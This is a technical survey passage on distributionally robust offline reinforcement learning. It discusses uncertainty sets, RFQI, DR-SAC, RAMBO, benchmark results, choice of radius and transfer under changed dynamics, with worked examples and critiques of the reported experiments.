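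A fixed penalty coefficient $\lambda$ also protects early steps more than late ones. With ten steps and $\lambda=5$, no future value from step five onwards exceeds 5, so the cap never applies and the learner plans those steps as if the dynamics could not change. A constrained set uses the same radius at every step, and reproducing that radius exactly would generally require $\lambda$ to vary by step and factor. The penalised value does give a guarantee for every radius $\sigma$ at once. If every factor stays within distance $\sigma$ of its nominal distribution, the policy's real value is at least its penalised value minus $\lambda\sigma H$.

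The loss of R2PVI, measured in penalised value, is at most of the following order, where $c$ is a coverage constant:

| Divergence | Loss, up to constants and logs | Factor from $\lambda$ at $H=10$, for $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $d^2H^2/\sqrt{cN}$ | none |
| KL | $\lambda e^{H/\lambda}\,d^2H\sqrt{1+H/\lambda}\,/\sqrt{cN}$ | $\lambda e^{H/\lambda}$: 22,000 and 27 |
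| Chi-square | $d^2H^2(1+3H/(4\lambda))/\sqrt{cN}$ | $1+3H/(4\lambda)$: 8.5 and 1.75 |

The chi-square bound is the first for linear features. The KL bound is still exponential, but the learner chooses $\lambda$, whereas Ma and colleagues must assume a lower bound on their dual variable. The total variation bound is weaker than those of DROP and DRPVI, and Tang and colleagues attribute this difference to a simpler proof.

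The coverage condition is also stricter than it looks. It must hold for all factors whose divergence from the nominal ones is at most the highest future value divided by $\lambda$, since beyond that limit an adversary's penalty would exceed anything it could gain. For total variation, whenever $\lambda$ is small enough to matter, that limit exceeds 1, so every distribution falls within it and the log must cover $\pi^\star$ however the factors change.

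Tang and colleagues tested R2PVI on a simulated linear problem like Liu and Xu's and on the American put option. With a suitable $\lambda$, its policies were as robust as those from constrained sets. R2PVI needed much less computation than the constrained methods and about as much as ordinary linear methods.

Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, address another computational problem, the difficulty of finding the best action in every state when actions are continuous. They add a second penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which makes the best policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$. For example, if two actions have values 5 and 4 and the reference policy picks the better one 20% of the time, the new policy at $\eta=1$ picks it 40% of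 the time.

In this online method, the learner interacts with the nominal environment and adds a bonus to poorly explored actions, whereas an offline learner would subtract a penalty. Gu and colleagues prove an average loss of order $d^2H^2/\sqrt N$ over $N$ episodes, for both constrained and penalised total variation, and test the method on a simulated linear problem. Their guarantee depends on collecting new data, though staying close to a trusted policy would suit offline learning too.

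## Do the methods work on control tasks with neural networks?

The linear methods need features chosen in advance. Such features are hard to write down for a walking robot, whose next state depends on the angles and speeds of all its joints. A neural network can learn features from the log, but most of the guarantees then no longer apply.

### Fitting the worst case by regression

Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) extends value iteration to large problems by replacing the table of Q-values with a function. Each pass computes the target $r+\gamma\max_bQ(s',b)$ for every record and fits a new function to these targets by least squares. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), which computes the targets under the worst-case dynamics in a total variation set of fixed mismatch radius $\sigma$. The set accounts for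 changed dynamics, but RFQI has no penalty for sampling error.

When states are continuous, the log usually has only one next state for each state-action pair. That is enough for a total variation set, because its dual is a plain average over nominal next states. If the lowest value of any state is zero, then

$$\min_p\mathbb E_p[V]=\max_\alpha\Big\{(1-\sigma)\,\alpha-\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[(\alpha-V(s'))_+\big]\Big\}$$

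where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For a fixed $\alpha$, a single recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate of the expression in braces.

The best $\alpha$ differs from pair to pair, so RFQI learns a function $g(s,a)$ that supplies it. The algorithm starts from $Q=0$ and repeats these steps:

1. For every state, set $V(s)=\max_bQ(s,b)$.
2. Choose the $g$ that minimises the average of $(g(s_i,a_i)-V(s'_i))_+-(1-\sigma)\,g(s_i,a_i)$ over the records.
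3. For each record, compute the target $r_i+\gamma\big[(1-\sigma)\,g(s_i,a_i)-(g(s_i,a_i)-V(s'_i))_+\big]$.
4. Fit a new $Q$ to the targets by least squares.

Step 2 is a quantile regression. The best $g(s,a)$ is the $(1-\sigma)$-quantile of the next-state value, so the worst case replaces the best $\sigma$ fraction of outcomes with zero. In the earlier example with next-state values of 10, 5 and 0 and a radius of 0.1, the quantile is 10 and the formula again gives 7.

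The function $g$ must not be too flexible. If it could fit the next-state value of every record exactly, the targets would average $0.9\times8=7.2$ in this example, which is not cautious enough.

### What the guarantee assumes

Like the linear methods with total variation sets, RFQI needs the lowest value over all states. Panaganti and colleagues therefore assume there is a fail state, such as having fallen and being unable to get up, which earns no reward and which the robot can't leave under any model in the set.

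With a fail state, the log also no longer has to cover the best policy in every state, which total variation sets otherwise require. The worst the adversary can do is send the robot to the fail state, whose value is already known to be zero. Estimation errors therefore accumulate only along paths in the nominal environment.

The coverage condition is otherwise strict. RFQI needs uniform concentrability, which means that the largest coefficient of any policy in the nominal environment, written $C_{\text{all}}$ here, must be finite. (The paper's constant $C$ is the square of $C_{\text{all}}$.) The guarantee also requires a class of Q-functions that is nearly closed under the robust update and a class for $g$ that nearly contains the right quantiles.

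If both classes meet their conditions exactly, then after enough passes the loss of robust value is, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, at most

$$\frac{16\,C_{\text{all}}}{\sigma(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ are the numbers of candidate functions for $Q$ and $g$. A loss of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of

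$$\frac{C_{\text{all}}^2\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{\sigma^2(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}$$

records. Panaganti and colleagues state the requirement with the fourth power of the effective horizon and say that it recovers the earlier tabular rate. But they allow a loss of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, while the tabular result allows only $\varepsilon$. On the same scale, RFQI's bound is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

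The factor $1/\sigma^2$ is probably avoidable. It comes from letting $g$ range up to $2/(\sigma(1-\gamma))$, although a quantile of the next-state value cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The theorem's bound is too loose to be informative for logs of realistic size. With a million records, a discount factor of 0.99 and a radius of 0.5, the bound on the loss is about 260,000 even if $C_{\text{all}}$ is 1 and each class contains a single function, while the highest possible value is only 100.

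A follow-up by Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, replaces the fixed radius with a penalty on divergence, as R2PVI does for linear features. Its offline algorithm covers a family of divergences. A hybrid version for total variation also collects new data from the nominal environment, so it needs only a weaker coverage condition but is no longer purely offline.

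Both theoretical guarantees for general function classes are therefore incomplete. P2MPO, the double-set method, needs the log to cover only the best robust policy, but it has no procedure for finding its policy. RFQI can be run as two regressions, but its guarantee needs a log that covers every policy.

### Cartpole and Hopper with changed physics

Panaganti and colleagues tested a heuristic variant of the RFQI algorithm in the theorem. It uses neural networks for $Q$ and $g$ and builds on Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), in which a separate network proposes actions that resemble those in the log. The policy may choose only among these proposals, with small adjustments. This restriction is a practical way to handle partial coverage, which the theorem rules out by assumption.

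All the main tests changed the environment after training. In Cartpole, where the policy pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, the log had 100,000 transitions from a trained policy that took a random action 30% of the time. Panaganti and colleagues then varied the strength of the push and the length of the pole, or replaced some of the policy's actions with random ones. When 40% of the actions were random, RFQI's average reward was 75% higher than FQI's. RFQI did about as well as a "soft-robust" online method that had trained on data from several different models.

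Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. RFQI learned a policy from a log of a million transitions. After the foot joint's stiffness was raised from 0 to 15, this policy still earned a reward of about 3,200, while FQI's policy earned about 1,400. RFQI was also more robust when the leg joint became stiffer or the actuators' range changed. TD3, a non-robust method that learns online, did well near the nominal settings but lost more reward as the changes grew.

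The log may have helped with the actuator test, because the policy that collected it had trained with actuator limits of 0.85 instead of the nominal 1. However, FQI used the same log, and RFQI also did better than FQI on a standard benchmark log when gravity, damping or friction changed.

### What a radius means when nothing is random

These results support the worst-case objective less than they seem to. Cartpole and Hopper are deterministic simulators, in which the state and action fix the next state. If a joint becomes slightly stiffer, the same action leads to a slightly different next state. Each of the two next states has probability 1 under its own model, so the total variation distance between the models is 1 however small the change in stiffness, and an uncertainty set of radius 0.5 around the original model excludes the stiffer one.

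The test with random actions, by contrast, lies inside the set. If 40% of the actions are random, at least 60% of the probability stays on the nominal next state, so the total variation distance is at most 0.4.

In a deterministic simulator, the total variation set also turns into something familiar. The worst case sends the robot to the fail state with probability $\sigma$ at every step, which gives

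$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\sigma)\max_bQ(s',b)$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a smaller discount factor. Panaganti and colleagues found by grid search that a radius of 0.5 worked best on both tasks. That radius lowers their discount factor from 0.99 to an effective 0.495, which gives an effective horizon of about two steps. A reward ten steps ahead gets a weight of less than 0.001.

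An imperfect $g$ doesn't change this much. As long as values are not negative, no choice of $g$ can raise a target above $r+\gamma(1-\sigma)V(s')$.

A short horizon may well make a policy more robust, because it puts the most weight on staying upright in the next moment. It also limits how much errors in the Q-network build up, which could help any offline learner, whether or not the dynamics change. Panaganti and colleagues trained FQI with a discount factor of 0.99. Comparing RFQI with FQI at 0.495 would show how much of RFQI's advantage comes from discounting alone.

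### A KL set around a learned model

The regression trick does not carry over to KL sets, because their dual takes the logarithm of an average. With a single recorded next state, the average of $e^{-V/\lambda}$ has only one term, and the dual reduces to

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{V(s')-\lambda\sigma\big\}=V(s')$$

The update no longer includes a worst case, so it is the same as the ordinary update. Estimating the average properly would require several next states for the same state and action, which a log of continuous states almost never contains.

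*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates the missing next states with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to produce samples resembling its data. The autoencoder generates several next states for a given state and action, and the average inside the logarithm runs over them. As in RFQI, a second function supplies the best dual variable for every state-action pair, so the learner doesn't need a separate search for each one.

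The rest of the method is a robust version of soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network alongside the Q-functions and adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of action. Each update moves the policy towards choosing actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Cui and colleagues prove that alternating between robust evaluation and this policy update converges to the best robust policy, assuming finitely many actions and exact updates. The experiments use continuous actions, neural networks and the learned model, so they again test a heuristic version of the proved method.

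Cui and colleagues compared DR-SAC with SAC, FQI, RFQI and two other non-robust methods, DDPG and CQL, but they didn't run every method on every task. Each log had a million transitions, and 30% to 50% of the actions were random. The table lists some of the results.

| Task | Change after training | Result | Changed dynamics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | length changed by 20% | DR-SAC 35% better than SAC | yes |
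| LunarLander | engine power changed by 20% | DR-SAC about 240, all others below 180 | yes |
| HalfCheetah | damping of the back leg changed by up to 50% | DR-SAC above 6,300, SAC falling below 5,950 | yes |
| Cartpole | some actions replaced by random ones | DR-SAC better than RFQI, mainly below 50% random actions | yes, through the actuator |
| Cartpole | noise of size 0.2 or 0.3 in the observed state | DR-SAC over 75% better than SAC and DDPG | no, only what the policy sees |

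The headline result is a reward 9.8 times SAC's in LunarLander with engine power reduced by 30%. Scores in this task can be negative, so a ratio becomes very large when the weaker method scores just above zero. The gap of at least 60 points at a 20% change is easier to interpret. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the advantage over SAC is only about 6%.

The comparison with RFQI is not quite fair. Cui and colleagues tuned DR-SAC's KL radius for robustness and then gave RFQI the same number as its total variation radius, 0.75 in Cartpole and 0.25 in LunarLander. A radius of 0.75 cuts the discount factor to about 0.25 and lies outside the range of 0.2 to 0.6 that RFQI's designers searched. RFQI and FQI also did poorly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even when the environment was unchanged. Cui and colleagues suggest that BCQ's restriction to logged behaviour works poorly on logs with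 many random actions, which would be a weakness of the base algorithm rather than the uncertainty set.

DR-SAC trained much faster than RFQI, taking 4 minutes rather than 93 on Cartpole and 36 minutes rather than 238 on LunarLander. RFQI takes 1,000 gradient steps to refit $g$ in each update, while DR-SAC takes only 5 to fit its dual function. When Cui and colleagues instead solved for the dual variable of each state-action pair separately, DR-SAC took more than 50 times as long to train and was no more robust.

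KL sets cannot add next states that have zero probability, so with deterministic simulators the exact robust objective is the same as SAC's for most of these tasks. The adversary can act only because the autoencoder's samples are spread around the true next state, so the radius measures caution relative to the learned model's noise.

This kind of caution could still be useful. A change in damping also shifts the next state slightly, and a policy that avoids states where a small shift is harmful should cope with it better. But the comparison with SAC doesn't isolate the effect of the worst case, because plain SAC learns from the recorded next states and has no learned model.

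### Training the model against the policy

RAMBO, the 2022 method of Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, uses no dual formula and instead trains a neural network to play the adversary. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, describe how it works:

1. Fit an ensemble of networks that predict the next state from the logged transitions.
2. Start from logged states and let the policy act in the learned model for a few steps.
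3. Train the policy and its Q-function on a mixture of logged and generated transitions.
4. Adjust the model so that the transitions it generates have lower value, while a likelihood term keeps its predictions close to the log.
5. Return to step 2.

The likelihood term limits the model's total error across state-action pairs, as in Uehara and Sun's method, so the adversary can change the model most where the log has few records. RAMBO therefore mainly addresses sampling error and partial coverage. Chen and colleagues list it as targeting changed dynamics, but its objective has no mismatch radius. If the adversary's weight stays fixed as the log grows, the adversary can still change the model slightly on well-covered pairs, which may give some protection against small changes in dynamics.

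Steps 3 and 4 are practical because they are ordinary gradient updates, which work with any differentiable model. However, the method lacks a guarantee because it relies on these updates. They may find a model that is only locally bad for the policy, in which case the policy's value under that model is not a lower bound. The policy and the model can also keep changing in response to each other without converging. Because the budget is shared, the problem RAMBO approximates may also be NP-hard.

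Newer methods also use adversarial models. ROMB (2025) pushes a learned model towards transitions that hurt the policy, while a second loss ties the model to the data. PLR-PVL (2024) trains several models and chooses among the futures they generate. Chen and colleagues call this a worst-case selection, but their published rule picks the future that most exceeds the Q-function's estimates, not the one with the lowest return. The rule is still a sensible way to find situations the policy has not mastered.

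### A common test for offline methods

Each of these methods was first tested on tasks and changes chosen for that paper. RobustRLlib runs the same tests on eight robust offline methods, including RFQI and RAMBO, and four standard ones. Its "DR-SAC" is an online algorithm that trains SAC in simulators with randomised physics. It is unrelated to the DR-SAC of Cui and colleagues, so the benchmark does not check their results.

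The main offline comparison has 110 settings, all of which differ from the environment that produced the log:

| Task | What changes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d | gravity, body shape, actuator strength | 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal |
| Robot hand opening a door | actuator strength; friction of the latch | 0.6 to 1.4 times; 2 to 5 times nominal |
| Point in a maze | actuator strength; friction; actions turned against the policy | strength down to 0.05 times nominal |
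| LunarLander | gravity; engine power; wind | engine power 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal |

Each log has about a million transitions. Chen and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds and averaged the scores over 20 episodes per setting. They rescaled the scores so that, usually, a random policy scores 0 and an expert or a good reference policy scores 100.

Over online and offline methods together, the robust ones scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups got worse as the changes grew. For offline methods alone, the gains depend heavily on the comparison:

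| Group of offline methods | Gain over the method's own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over the average of all standard methods (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Generative model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

The middle column better measures what robustness adds. All three generative methods build on IQL, a strong standard offline method, and most of their 9.8-point advantage disappears when they are compared with IQL. The last column's average of standard methods also includes two online algorithms, which trained on a partly different set of tasks.

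Neither RFQI nor RAMBO has a matching base algorithm in the library, so Chen and colleagues leave both out of the middle column. The only entry whose interval excludes zero comes from a single method, ATLA-IQL, which trains an adversary to distort the policy's observations rather than the dynamics. Among the generative methods, ROMB trains its model against the policy, but FWM has no adversary. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a minimax objective over transition models improves offline learning.

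Differences in how RFQI and RAMBO were run also affect a direct comparison of their scores with the others. RFQI's scores come from its best checkpoint, while the other methods' scores come from their final one. RAMBO has an extra term that pulls its policy towards the logged actions. On Walker2d, its adversary has a weight of zero, so there it is a model-based method that does not train against a worst case.

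A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it performed well. Chen and colleagues chose RORL for their hardest tests as the strongest robust offline method, although it was designed for noisy observations. RORL trains ten Q-functions, lowers the value of actions on which they disagree and smooths the policy over nearby states. On Hopper, its score fell below half its nominal level when changes in friction, mass and actuator strength were combined with pushes, noise and delayed actions. Of the individual sources, the changes in dynamics lowered the score most.

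## How should the uncertainty set be chosen, and when is the worst case the wrong target?

All the guarantees against changed dynamics assume the mismatch radius $\sigma$ is given, and in most of the control experiments it was chosen by testing several values on the changed task. A user about to send a robot to a new warehouse can't do this, because the test requires data from the new warehouse, which the robot hasn't entered yet.

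### What a wrong radius costs

A KL set keeps slow steps safe but lets the fall probability of a fast step rise. The warehouse robot switches to the slow pace once that probability can rise from 5% to 7.4%, which happens at a radius of about 0.0053. Because the robot has only two policies to choose from, all radii on the same side of this value lead to the same choice.

| Fall probability on the new floor | Return with a radius below 0.0053 (fast pace) | Return with a radius above 0.0053 (slow pace) | Loss from the wrong choice |
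|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.90 | 6 | 0.90, radius too large |
| 0.06 | 6.49 | 6 | 0.49, radius too large |
| 0.10 | 5.26 | 6 | 0.74, radius too small |
| 0.20 | 3.57 | 6 | 2.43, radius too small |

If the new floor is at least as slippery as the old one, too large a radius lowers the return by at most 0.90, while too small a radius can lower it by up to 5. This favours caution when the probability of a bad floor is unknown, but the worst case may be the wrong target when that probability can be estimated. For example, if every new floor is either dry or polished, with fall probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, the slow pace has the higher average return only when more than 55% of the floors are polished. A radius of 0.0207 selects the slow pace even when only 1% of them are polished.

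A learner can also minimise regret, the gap between its return and that of the best policy for the floor it encounters. On these two floors, regret is at most 0.74 at the fast pace but can reach 0.90 at the slow pace, so this learner chooses the fast pace. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compares the two objectives in control problems with uncertain disturbances. Two regret-based controllers best balanced robustness and performance, while one that minimised worst-case cost was too conservative.

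If the uncertainty set has the wrong shape, no choice of radius will fix it. A total variation set includes models in which slow steps can also end in a fall, so the fast pace has a robust value of $1/(0.145+0.9\sigma)$ and the slow pace $0.6/(0.1+0.9\sigma)$. The fast pace's value is larger at every radius, so a learner using this set never chooses the slow pace, even though it is the right one on a polished floor.

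### Where a radius can come from

The log can determine only the data radius $\kappa$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, suggests building the set from confidence intervals around the observed frequencies and adjusting each interval to the number of observations. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) gives closed-form radii for some distances. With these radii, the robust value bounds the out-of-sample value with high probability. They cover sampling error, so the mismatch radius has to be set using information from outside the log.

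**Domain knowledge.** An engineer is more likely to have a view on how much the fall rate could rise than on the right KL radius. For fast steps, "at most twice as many falls" translates into a radius of 0.0207. But the same radius lets a transition of probability 0.5 rise only to about 0.6, while one of probability 0.001 can rise nearly thirteenfold, to almost 0.013. Setting a separate radius for each state-action pair avoids applying one radius to such different transitions, and robust value iteration works with it unchanged. The user can also hold constant the parts of the environment that won't change. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) does this for one-step decisions. It models uncertainty in the separate conditional distributions that make up the environment, because a single ball around the whole training distribution is so large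 that it leads to overly conservative policies.

**Data from several environments.** With logs from several warehouses, the user can measure each one's distance from the nominal model. If the next warehouse comes from the same population as $m$ earlier ones, it lies farther away than all of them with probability at most $1/(m+1)$, so 19 warehouses give 95% coverage for a single distance. Measuring the distances accurately requires long logs. Two logs of 100 fast steps from the same dry floor differ by about 0.025 in total variation on average, and a real change of that size is enough to make the slow pace better.

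*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a similar rule outside reinforcement learning, setting the radius to a high quantile of past forecast errors that depends on current conditions. It then fine-tunes the radius to improve the decisions, with separate penalties for growing too large and for collapsing.

One way to choose the radius is to train a policy at each of several radii and test the policies in a simulator with altered physics. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025), raising the radius up to a tuned value consistently lowered the long-run cost across training datasets. The control study of regret also found that a positive radius beat the non-robust controller on new data, but it notes that the best radius can't be computed in practice because it depends on the unknown true distribution.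 A radius tuned in a simulator is tested only against the changes the simulator's designer thought of.

**Adaptive radii.** Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start training with a small KL radius and enlarge it as the policy improves. Their schedule uses the dual variable $\lambda$ of the KL worst case, which measures how much one more unit of radius costs at a given step:

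$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\sigma}=-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E[\lambda]$$

where $V$ is the robust value of the current policy and the average is over the state-action pairs that it visits under the worst model. For the always-fast robot at a radius of 0.0207, $\lambda$ is about 7.0 while the robot is upright, and raising the radius by 0.001 lowers the robust value by about 0.033. After each round of training, the method updates the radius by

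$$\sigma\leftarrow\sigma-\eta\Big(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E[\lambda]+2\alpha(\sigma-\sigma_{\text{target}})\Big)$$

with step size $\eta$ and pacing parameter $\alpha$. Robustness that costs little lets the radius grow towards its target, and robustness that costs a lot holds it back. On simulated control tasks, the average return under perturbations was 24.1% higher than with fixed or hand-made schedules. The user still has to choose the target, though. The update also stops short of it, at the point where the two terms cancel, so $\alpha$ partly determines the final radius. The method addresses unstable training and collects new data as it learns, so it is not an offline method.

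### An adversary that sees the order

Most of the algorithms so far take the worst case separately for each state-action pair. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and Si (2025) object that the resulting worst case may be an environment that could not exist. In their example, a shop's next stock level is its current stock plus its order minus demand. Customers don't react to the order, but an adversary with a separate uncertainty set for each pair can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one.

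The effect shows up in a single week. Say a large order earns 10 if demand is high and nothing if it is low, while a small order earns 2 and 6. The probability $p$ of high demand lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the adversary picks $p$ separately for each order, the large one is worth 3 and the small one 3.2, so the shop always orders little. If $p$ must be the same for both, a shop that places the large order with probability 2/7 earns

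$$\tfrac27\cdot10p+\tfrac57\,(6-4p)=\tfrac{30}{7}\approx4.29$$

whatever $p$ is. Neither order on its own guarantees more than 3.2, so the shop has to randomise to get this protection.

State-wise rectangularity, or S-rectangularity, allows such links between the actions in one state while keeping different states independent. The Bellman update then chooses a probability $\varphi(a)$ for every action before the adversary moves:

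$$V(s)=\max_\varphi\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a\varphi(a)\sum_{s'}P_{s,a}(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

This is harder to compute than a separate minimum for each action. Randomised policies can also be hard to defend in practice. Grand-Clément gives the example of a doctor who would have to explain why a treatment decision depends partly on a random number generator.

The state-wise sets that Li, Wang and Si analyse are looser than their inventory example, in which demand is the same after every order. The sets limit only the total divergence across the $A$ actions in a state, to $A\sigma$. An adversary that keeps every action within $\sigma$ also stays within this total, so the state-wise set contains the action-wise set of the same radius and is at least as pessimistic about every policy. In their KL experiment, with six order sizes and a radius of 1/6, the adversary could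 use the whole budget on one order and raise the probability of one demand level from 10% to about 69%, compared with about 31% if each order had a separate budget. State-wise sets are therefore less conservative than action-wise sets only if the user gives them a smaller budget or builds in the actual link between actions.

A state-wise uncertainty set also cannot capture links across states, so the adversary can still make demand high when the shelves are empty and low when they are full.

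The table compares how many simulator samples state-wise sets require, up to constant and logarithmic factors. $P_{\min}$ is again the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model.

| Result | Set | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | KL | $S^2A^2/(P_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)^4\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | chi-square | $S^2A^3(1+\sigma)^2/\big((\sqrt{1+\sigma}-1)^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\big)$ |
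| Li, Wang and Si | KL and chi-square | $SA/(P_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Lower bound, Yang and colleagues | chi-square | $SA\min\{1/(1-\gamma),\,1/\sigma\}/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

With 16 states, 4 actions, $P_{\min}=0.05$ and a radius of 0.1, the new KL rate is 128,000 times smaller than the old one. The old proof controlled the error over the whole space of randomised policies, while the new one is based on how sensitive the worst case is to errors in the nominal model. The new rate holds for every positive radius and stays finite as the radius goes to zero. In simulations with up to 1,000 states or actions, the error grew no faster than the theory predicts.

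In slides for AISTATS 2026, Li, Wang and Si conclude that state-wise sets are "statistically no harder" than action-wise ones. That held when compared with the older KL bounds for action-wise sets, but the 2026 bound by Wang, Bastian and colleagues is lower at small radii. Li, Wang and Si leave offline learning to future work.

Some realistic sets fit none of these structures. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives the example of systems with several components, and notes that Bellman equations typically fail there. Grand-Clément shows that the best policy may then need a memory. In his example, slightly retold, a robot stands at a junction of two corridors. One leads to a station that pays 1 and the other to an empty room, but nobody knows which, and the robot returns to the junction after each visit. At $\gamma=0.9$, the guaranteed return depends heavily on what the adversary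 may do:

| What the adversary may choose | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| The end of each corridor separately | 0 |
| Any random mixture of the two layouts | 2.37 |
| One of the two layouts, fixed for good | 4.29 |

In the first case, both corridors can lead to the empty room, so the robot expects no reward. In the last case, it picks a corridor at random, sees where the corridor ends, and chooses correctly from then on. But for non-rectangular sets in general, finding the best policy can be NP-hard.

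### States that only the new environment visits

A change in dynamics can send the robot to places where its log has almost no records. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure this problem for a learner that collects its own data in the nominal environment but must perform well under changed dynamics. Their supremal visitation ratio is

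$$C_{\text{vr}}=\sup_{\pi,h,s}\frac{q_h^\pi(s)}{d_h^\pi(s)}$$

where $d_h^\pi(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ in the nominal environment, and $q_h^\pi(s)$ is the same probability under the model in the set that is worst for $\pi$. Without model mismatch the ratio is 1. If the robot enters a steep ramp once in a million episodes, a total variation radius of 0.1 can raise that probability to 10%, for a ratio of 100,000. A KL radius of 0.1 can raise it to about 1.2%, for a ratio of 12,000.

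ORBIT, an algorithm by He and colleagues, runs robust value iteration with a bonus for rarely tried actions, so that the learner explores them. For total variation sets, it needs on the order of $C_{\text{vr}}S^3AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of $H$ steps. They also prove that any algorithm has a total loss of at least order $\sqrt{C_{\text{vr}}K}$ over $K$ episodes on some problems, so the dependence on the ratio $C_{\text{vr}}$ is unavoidable.

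The ratio can be exponentially large. He and colleagues construct problems with $C_{\text{vr}}=2^{2A}$ by making a critical state exponentially rare in the nominal environment but common under the worst model. Every algorithm loses at least on the order of $2^A\sqrt K$ on some such problem. With 10 actions, the ratio is about a million, and the average loss per episode may barely fall during the first million or so episodes. A fail state removes this difficulty for total variation sets, because the worst case then only makes the other states rarer.

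Offline theorems assume that the log covers whatever the best robust policy visits under every model in the set. As He and colleagues note, such assumptions bypass exploration. The problem remains in the coverage coefficient. When the log comes from policies run in the nominal environment, no state can appear in it more often than it would under the policy that visits that state most. If no policy spends more than a millionth of its time on the ramp, at most a millionth of the log can come from there, and a total variation set can then push $SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}$ to a million or more. Because this coefficient is a factor in the bound on the number of records, the bound can be too large to be useful even though it is polynomial.

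A less demanding remedy is to start some episodes on the ramp. This amounts to having a simulator for one state, and it helps most if the user knows which states will be common under the new dynamics.

### A little data from the new environment

Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that robust methods are overly conservative because they assume that no data from the deployment environment are available. For the warehouse robot, a trial of about 360 fast steps on the new floor is enough to choose the right pace with probability above 95%, whether the floor is dry or polished. After the trial, the robot earns 6.90 on a dry floor and 6 on a polished one, and no fixed policy earns both. During the trial, however, it falls about 18 times on a dry floor or 36 times on a polished one. A worst-case policy is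 the better choice if those falls are unacceptable, if the floor will change again after the trial, or if one policy must serve many sites.

Transfer methods combine such a trial with the old log. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, assume that the learner knows a bound $\nu$ on the sum of absolute changes in the next-state probabilities of each pair. Their learner explores the new environment with two upper bounds on each action's value, one from the new data alone and one from all the data with an allowance for the shift, and uses the smaller. A companion algorithm based on lower bounds then picks the final policy. After $K$ new episodes, its loss is at most of order

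$$H\min\Big\{\sqrt{\frac{SA}{K}},\;H\nu_{\max}+\sqrt{\frac{S}{N/C_\nu+K/A}}\Big\}$$

where $\nu_{\max}$ is the largest shift bound, $N$ is the number of old episodes, and $C_\nu$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a pair in the new environment and how often the old log shows it. A lower bound of nearly the same form shows that the learner can't do much better.

The old log stops helping once the number of new episodes $K$ exceeds about $SA/(H\nu_{\max})^2$. With 16 states, 4 actions and ten steps, the threshold is 640,000 episodes for a shift $\nu_{\max}$ of 0.001 but only 64 for a shift of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Old data are thus valuable when the environment has barely changed but add little after a large change.

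Transfer still requires a guess at the size of the shift. Wu and colleagues cite a result for one-step problems that no method is guaranteed to benefit from shifted data without some prior knowledge of the shift. But overestimating the shift does less harm in transfer than in robust learning, where too large a $\sigma$ keeps the policy overcautious for as long as it is in use. If $\nu$ is too large, a transfer method ignores the old log and learns from new data.

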